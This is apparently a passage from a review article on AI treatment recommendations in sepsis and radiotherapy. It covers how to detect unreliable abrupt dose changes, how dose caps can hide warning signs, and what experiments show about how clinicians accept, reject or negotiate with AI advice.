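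The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model is unreliable in 5% of cases, recommends a jump in 40% of those, and recommends one in only 2% of the rest. Out of 1,000 cases:

- 50 are unreliable, and 20 of these have a jump.
- 950 are reliable, and 19 of these have a jump.

When the model recommends a jump, the chance that it is unreliable in that case is therefore 20/39, or 51%, about ten times the usual rate. When there is no jump, the chance is 30/961, or about 3%. A jump is a good reason to look more closely, but the absence of one is only mildly reassuring, because 30 of the 50 unreliable cases have no jump.

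The chance that a jump comes from an unreliable model depends heavily on how often a sound model would recommend one, which varies with the patient. If the patient's blood pressure has just collapsed, a sound model might recommend a jump in 30% of cases, and the chance is only 7%. It rises to 91% if nothing about the patient has changed, when a sound model might recommend a jump in 0.2% of cases. Doctors should therefore consider whether something that has happened to the patient explains the jump.

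Real figures are harder to get, but the sepsis model of Jia and colleagues allows a rough comparison. It recommended the largest possible dose change for 756 test patients, while clinicians made a change that large for only 57. If clinicians had the frequency about right, the model recommended an unnecessary jump for more than nine in ten of those 756 patients. Clinicians may have been too slow to change the dose in some cases, but most of the model's jumps could be right only if clinicians had missed hundreds of patients who needed one.

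The hospital can also train several models and check whether they agree on a jump. Continuing with the invented numbers, suppose they disagree on 70% of the unreliable jumps but only 10% of the reliable ones. Disagreement then raises the chance that a jump is unreliable from 51% to 88%. Agreement lowers it to 26%, so about a quarter of the jumps that pass this check would still be unreliable.

### Checking the input

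Repeating a measurement is often the easiest check. A nurse can level the pressure sensor or take a cuff reading within a minute or two, and a blood gas machine on the ward can repeat a lactate nearly as fast. If the patient is visibly deteriorating, staff can increase treatment modestly while they wait.

Medical laboratories have an automatic version of this, called a delta check. Software compares each new result with the patient's previous one and holds the new result for review if the two differ by more than a set limit. The check is meant to catch samples that were labelled with the wrong patient's name or spoiled, for example by fluid from a drip.

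False alarms are the main drawback, because errors are rare and sick people's results do change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one sample in 1,000 is mislabelled, and that the check flags half of those and 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 samples, it flags 50 mislabelled ones and 1,998 correct ones. Only about 2% of the alarms are for mislabelled samples, and the staff who review them may stop taking them seriously.

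Laboratories can reduce the problem by choosing tests whose results normally change slowly. The average size of a person's red blood cells barely changes from day to day, so a big difference suggests a mix-up unless the patient has had a transfusion. Lactate can double within hours in a patient with sepsis, so a large change is much weaker evidence of one.

The same reasoning applies to a delta check on a model's advice. In an intensive-care unit, a check that flags every large dose change may mostly flag patients who have got worse. A better rule compares the change in the advice with the change in the inputs. A rise in the recommended dose from 0.04 to 0.786 is less surprising after a collapse in blood pressure than when every reading differs from the last by no more than normal measurement error.

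### Checking the model

The gap between the top two ratings is useful only with an estimate of its error. A lead of 0.01 with an error of 1 means the options are effectively tied, so the system could keep the current dose or show both. A lead of 5 with the same error rules out a tie, but if the error estimate is wrong, as it often is for rare actions, the top-rated action may still be overrated.

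If a model rates doses of 0.04 and 0.786 highly but every dose between them poorly, the pattern is probably due to noise in at least one of the estimates. With most drugs, the body's response usually changes smoothly with dose.

Training several models, with different seeds or on different samples of the records, reveals errors that vary between training runs but not errors the models share. In Lu's experiments, the main differences between the models and clinicians were the same for every seed. Five models that lack the patient's treatment history could all recommend the same excessive dose.

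Counting similar records can reveal some problems that agreement does not. Earlier sections described penalties that use the density of the records during training, but a system can also report this density with each recommendation. It needs two counts, one of similar patients and one of similar patients who received the recommended action. A low first count means that the patient is unfamiliar and all the ratings are doubtful, while a low second count suggests that the model has overrated a rare action. Systems that sort patients into groups can hide the fact that a patient is unfamiliar because, as Liu and colleagues note, even an outlier goes into the nearest group. These systems should also report how far the patient is from the centre of the group.

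Liu and colleagues combined several of these checks. They drew 100 random samples of patients, with replacement, from 21,189 intensive-care stays and trained a model on each, which gave 100 estimates of the value of every action in every state. Their system sorts the possible doses into those about as good as the top one, those significantly worse and those that never occur in the records for that state, rather than recommending a single dose. If the current dose is in the first group, the doctor can see that there is little reason to jump.

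### What 99% confidence left out

The same system rated 69.9% of clinicians' actions as suboptimal with 99% confidence. There are better explanations for this than doctors making a detectable mistake in more than two-thirds of their decisions.

The 99% is the level of confidence that two sets of estimates differ, which is much easier to establish than that one treatment is better for patients. Liu and colleagues used a statistical test to compare the 100 values for the top-rated action with the 100 for each alternative. By a rough calculation, an alternative fails this test if its value is lower in about 64% to 69% of random pairings, depending on how many comparisons the test corrects for. With 10,000 samples instead of 100, less than 52% would be enough, even with the same hospital records.

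Resampling also can't detect biases or coincidences in the original records, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because every sample contains them. If a dose is missing from the records, all 100 models are trained on data that understate the patient's treatment. If doctors gave more drugs to patients who looked worse in ways the data don't show, all 100 models will tend to underestimate the drugs' benefit. Liu and colleagues found this bias against treatment when a state mixed patients of different severity. They reduced it by grouping patients more carefully, but some of the mixing remained.

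Two of the paper's results are reasons to doubt the model. Changing the reward to include short-term improvement lowered the share of rejected actions from 69.9% to 64.0%, so some of the rejections depended on a design choice that the confidence level doesn't account for. And by the model's estimates, clinicians' treatment was not significantly better than giving every patient no vasopressor and the least fluid. Doctors shouldn't make a large change to treatment because of a model that can't detect a benefit from treating septic shock, however high its reported confidence.

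### What a cap hides

When a laboratory finds that a patient's potassium has risen from 4.0 to 7.5, it holds the result, checks the sample and, if the result is real, phones the ward. A system that caps dose changes and shows only the capped figure is like a laboratory that reports 4.5 because a smaller change is more usual.

Suppose the cap is 0.1 mcg/kg/min and two patients are on no norepinephrine. The model chooses 0.12 for one and 0.786 for the other, but both doctors see a recommendation of 0.1. A choice of 0.12 is close to an ordinary starting dose, while 0.786 means that either the patient is in great danger or the model has gone wrong. Neither doctor can tell which dose the model chose for their patient. The cap limits the immediate harm from a bad estimate, but it also hides the best clue that the estimate is bad.

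The system should therefore always record the uncapped recommendation, along with the inputs, the ratings of the main options, the number of similar records and the model version. Someone should promptly review large gaps between the capped and uncapped figures, since a patient who really needs 0.786 can't wait for a monthly audit. At the invented rates above, a 20-bed unit that gets advice every four hours would have four to five jumps a day to review, about half of them from an unreliable model. That seems manageable, though a unit with many unstable patients would have more.

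Taken together, the records also show how often the cap takes effect. A cap that applies to one patient in a hundred is an occasional safeguard, but if it applies to one in five, it is determining many of the recommendations, and the developers should find out why. A sudden rise in the rate after a software update could mean that the new version has a fault, or that a hospital device has started sending readings in different units.

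Some systems have no uncapped recommendation to record, because the model can choose only among small steps. The nearest equivalent is a run of maximum steps in the same direction. Five increases of 0.1 in a row may be a sensible response to a worsening patient, but they may also add up to a large jump to a dose whose benefit the model overestimates.

Training a model to make smoother recommendations can also hide the warning. Suppose that, in the invented example, this training cuts jumps from 40% to 4% of unreliable cases and from 2% to 0.2% of the others, without correcting any underlying errors. A jump still means a 51% chance that the model is unreliable, but now only 2 of the 50 unreliable cases have one. Developers who smooth a model's advice therefore need to check for other signs of trouble, such as sparse records and disagreement between models, even when the advice looks steady.

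## How clinicians respond when AI proposes a change

Even with automatic checks on abrupt advice, the last safeguard in most proposed systems is a doctor who decides whether to follow each recommendation. Researchers have used simulated patients, written cases and old records to study how doctors make these decisions, so the decisions did not affect any patient's treatment.

### Stopping an extreme dose

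*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, which had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. After examining a patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and the vasopressor norepinephrine for the next hour, then saw a recommendation on a screen and could revise the doses. The doctors believed the advice came from an AI system that had done well on past records, but the researchers had written it. The advice was safe for four of the six patients. For the other two, it was an extreme under- or overdose, such as a large increase in norepinephrine for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

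The researchers then asked whether the doctor would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases where doctors asked for a senior colleague's opinion, on the assumption that the colleague would reject the advice. In their abstract, Festor and colleagues compare the 92% with the 29%, which doesn't include requests for a second opinion. Doctors asked for one after 36% of the safe recommendations, so the comparable figure for safe advice is at least 36%.

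About two in five of the recommendations that doctors stopped were therefore safe. In a real hospital that share would be higher, because a usable system would seldom recommend an extreme dose. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and doctors stopped the same percentages of safe and unsafe recommendations, they would stop about 35 safe ones for every unsafe one. Many of those refusals would do no harm, since the doctors' own first choices for the same patient varied widely, but others could leave a patient on a failing treatment plan.

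Doctors who refused to let a machine give a dose could still be influenced by its advice. The average norepinephrine dose shifted by 0.08 mcg/kg/min after unsafe advice, as much as an ordinary starting dose, and by 0.01 after safe advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), the companion paper, covers 19 of the doctors. Their final doses were 0.30 from the unsafe advice and 0.04 from the safe advice. If those 19 were typical and the shifts were towards the advice, doctors moved about a fifth of the way to it in both cases. An extreme recommendation can therefore move the dose further than a moderate one, even when most doctors reject it. The doctors who moved most tended to ask for a second opinion, which might correct some of these errors on a real ward.

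For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse also made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the recommendation to accepting it.

### Where the doctors looked

The companion paper covers the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked. Their gaze settled on the AI screen about 960 times on average when the advice was unsafe and 700 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than the four explanations beside it. The doctors did not look more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues conclude that the doctors showed no outward sign of trying to work out why the advice was wrong.

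The clinicians may not have needed to check the chart, because a doctor who has just examined a patient can reject a wildly excessive dose on the number alone. Skipping the chart would be more worrying if the dose were only moderately wrong, since the chart might then contain the evidence of the error.

The result is weak evidence against explanations in general. For each patient, the safe and unsafe recommendations came with identical explanations, so doctors had little chance of spotting an unsafe recommendation by reading its explanation. Nagendran and colleagues also caution that they had too few doctors to detect a difference in attention to the explanations.

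### Advice that is only moderately wrong

Nagendran's team deliberately chose extreme errors and noted that borderline advice might have given different results. The 83% figure is probably too high for errors that are harder to see, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the usual problem because it used real advice from an imperfect model. For each patient, the model finds the 100 most similar records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. The researchers gave each of 228 American critical-care physicians four to six complicated written cases, all but one with the model's advice. Five specialists had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the advice, and a choice counted as optimal if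 they had rated it highest.

Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, well above the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the advice. Unaided physicians chose optimally 47.1% of the time. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the advice helped.

Physicians often improved on poor advice by choosing a treatment one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor instead of two. In these cases, treatments one step away were far more likely to be optimal than those further away, so a physician who moved most of the way towards the poor advice could end up at the best treatment. If the model had been wrong by several steps, the same habit would have led physicians to a bad treatment. With only six cases, we can't tell whether the model is more often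 wrong by one step or by several.

Physicians also sometimes followed poor advice exactly. They chose the exact treatment the model recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

### Moving a radiation dose towards the advice

Doctors sometimes adjust the dose partway through a course of radiation for cancer. Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, asked 13 clinicians to do this for past patients. Nine clinicians each assessed eight patients with lung cancer, and eight each assessed nine patients with liver cancer (four did both), which gave 144 decisions. For each patient, the clinician chose a dose for the remaining sessions, saw the recommendation of an AI system called ARCliDS, and chose again.

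The system often recommends large changes. *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)* (Niraula, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system's recommendations typically differed from the doses patients had received by 0.61 gray (the unit of radiation dose) per session for lung cancer and 2.96 gray for liver cancer. Both differences are about 30% of the standard dose, which is 2 gray for lung and 10 gray for liver. These recommendations rest on little data, because the system had full measurements for only 67 lung patients and 71 liver patients.

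After seeing the advice, clinicians changed 41 of the 72 lung decisions (57%) and 34 of the 72 liver decisions (47%), mostly towards the recommended dose. They tended to make larger changes when the recommendation was further from their first choice, with correlations of 0.53 for lung and 0.60 for liver.

These correlations overstate the influence of the advice, because both quantities are measured from the clinician's first choice. If clinicians had ignored the AI, kept half their doses and picked the rest again at random, the correlation would still be about 0.3, assuming all the doses had the same spread. A group that decided twice without advice would have shown how much of the movement was due to the AI. The correlations also don't show what fraction of the gap clinicians closed. But the clinicians agreed with one another slightly more after seeing the advice, as one would expect if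 it drew them towards the same dose.

Acceptance depended on more than the size of the change. One clinician cut a liver dose from 7 to 4 gray per session when the system recommended 4.2. The same clinician changed none of the lung doses and explained that several major trials had found no benefit from raising them.

There is little sign that the changes improved treatment. By the system's own estimates, they raised the chance of controlling the tumour without complications by an average of 0.1 percentage points for lung and 0.6 for liver.

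### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

Many clinicians neither accept nor reject a recommendation outright. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four sepsis patients from past records. For three of the patients, the clinicians saw advice from a retrained version of the AI Clinician. The researchers picked moments when its advice differed from common practice.

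- Seven clinicians ignored the advice in every decision.
- Twelve negotiated, accepting some parts of a recommendation and rejecting or delaying others.
- Three accepted a recommendation entirely or not at all, depending on the case.
- Two trusted the system enough to accept at least part of its advice every time.

The advice had no influence on half of the negotiators' 36 decisions, and they accepted it in full in only six. Sometimes they took the advice on fluid but not on the vasopressor, or agreed with the treatment but not the amount. Some agreed with both treatments but not with starting them together. One would have given the fluid first and added the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond.

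In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) found the same habit among 25 physicians completing specialist training. When the system recommended a second vasopressor for one patient, many wanted to see how the patient responded to fluid before adding the drug. The researchers also observed six hospital teams, and a clinician on one of them explained the reasoning: "response to treatment is diagnostic information."

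Clinicians can turn a jump into a series of smaller steps. A trial that recorded only whether they followed the advice would count this as a rejection, even if the patient was on both recommended treatments two hours later. The delay can also reduce the benefit, because the model's estimate is for starting both immediately.

### Small steps that add up

Clinicians probably accept small changes more readily than large ones. In the radiotherapy study, they were more confident in liver doses close to the standard one, although the link was weak for lung doses. In *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes*, general practitioners cited cost and side effects as reasons for their scepticism when an AI model recommended replacing one class of drug with another. But none of these researchers compared equally good small and large changes. In Festor's experiment, the extreme doses were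 also the wrong ones, so doctors may have been reacting to either property.

Clinicians can also find a recommendation too small to take seriously. In the 2023 study, the system's dose bands included 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her".

Small changes are often easier to reverse, but this depends on the treatment. A nurse can undo a small increase in the norepinephrine dose within minutes, while even a small extra dose of radiation is permanent.

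Small recommendations can be dangerous because each one can look harmless. Suppose a model wrongly recommends raising a patient's norepinephrine from 0.10 to 0.40 mcg/kg/min. If it recommends this in one jump, and doctors catch the error as often as they caught the extreme errors in the simulation, the increase goes ahead 17% of the time. If it recommends six hourly increases of 0.05, and doctors have a 10% chance of stopping each one, all six go ahead 53% of the time. The 10% is invented, and the calculation treats the six decisions as independent, although a doctor who accepted the first increase may well accept the second for the same reason.

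However, the team can check the patient's response after each step. If blood pressure rises above the target, someone will probably notice by the second or third hour, but damage from reduced blood flow to the bowel may take longer to appear. None of the experiments in this section tested a series of small errors, because each included only one round of advice per patient.

### What a recommendation should show

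A screen that reads "norepinephrine 0.15" leaves the doctor to work out what would change and why it matters. A fuller version might give three more pieces of information (the numbers are invented):

- **Change from the current plan:** up from 0.10 to 0.15, and up by 0.10 in total since the last full review at 8 a.m.
- **Expected gain:** 71 survivors in 100 similar patients, compared with 70 if the dose stays at 0.10, with an error of about 2 on the difference.
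- **Cost of waiting:** less than 0.1 survivors in 100 for a delay of one hour.

This doctor could reasonably wait an hour to see whether fluid alone is enough. The running total is meant to reveal a series of small increases, and a hospital could require a new assessment once the total passes a set limit.

Researchers have tested parts of such a display. Sivaraman and colleagues randomised the 228 physicians in their experiment to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or a list of options to avoid. Physicians shown one recommendation made optimal choices in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.9% for those shown options to consider and 42.9% for those shown options to avoid. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant. The researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians' own judgement, but found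 no evidence that they did. It is therefore reasonable to show one recommendation first and keep the alternatives a click away.

Showing the expected gain has had mixed results. In the 2023 study, some clinicians found a chart scoring five possible treatments persuasive, but as a group they agreed with the AI no more often when they saw the chart than when they saw only the recommendation. The physicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* could select a treatment and see the estimated risk for similar patients who had received it. A clear difference in risk persuaded some to choose one treatment over another. When there was no difference, some felt reassured about keeping to their usual practice. The display gave no estimate for treatments with fewer than ten similar patients, which frustrated physicians who wanted to know about those treatments.

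That study also suggests that advice can counter treatment inertia just by mentioning an option. When the AI mentioned diuretics for a patient with excess fluid, 12 of 19 physicians considered giving them and nine did. Only one of the six physicians who saw no AI considered them. Some physicians also abandoned a plan after learning that few colleagues had chosen it. Showing what other clinicians did may therefore prevent an eccentric decision, but it could also reinforce status quo bias when the unusual option is right. These numbers are too small to show how often physicians react in these ways.

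The other parts of the display are only proposals. None of these studies tested whether stating the change from the current plan, or the running total, helps doctors catch errors, and none tested stating the expected harm from waiting. In 2023, Sivaraman and colleagues suggested that software could compare starting several treatments at once with starting them one after another. That would give negotiating clinicians an estimate of the harm from the delay they prefer.

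Designers would need to label these figures carefully, because a reinforcement learning system's values are easy to misread. These values are calculated as if the team will follow the policy from the next decision onward, so the gap between "no change" and the recommended change is only the loss from waiting for one decision. The system would have to estimate separately the gain over keeping the current dose for good. If each delay means 0.5 fewer survivors per 100 patients, a doctor who sees "0.5" at ten decisions in a row might reasonably wait every time, and the total loss would be about 5 survivors per 100.
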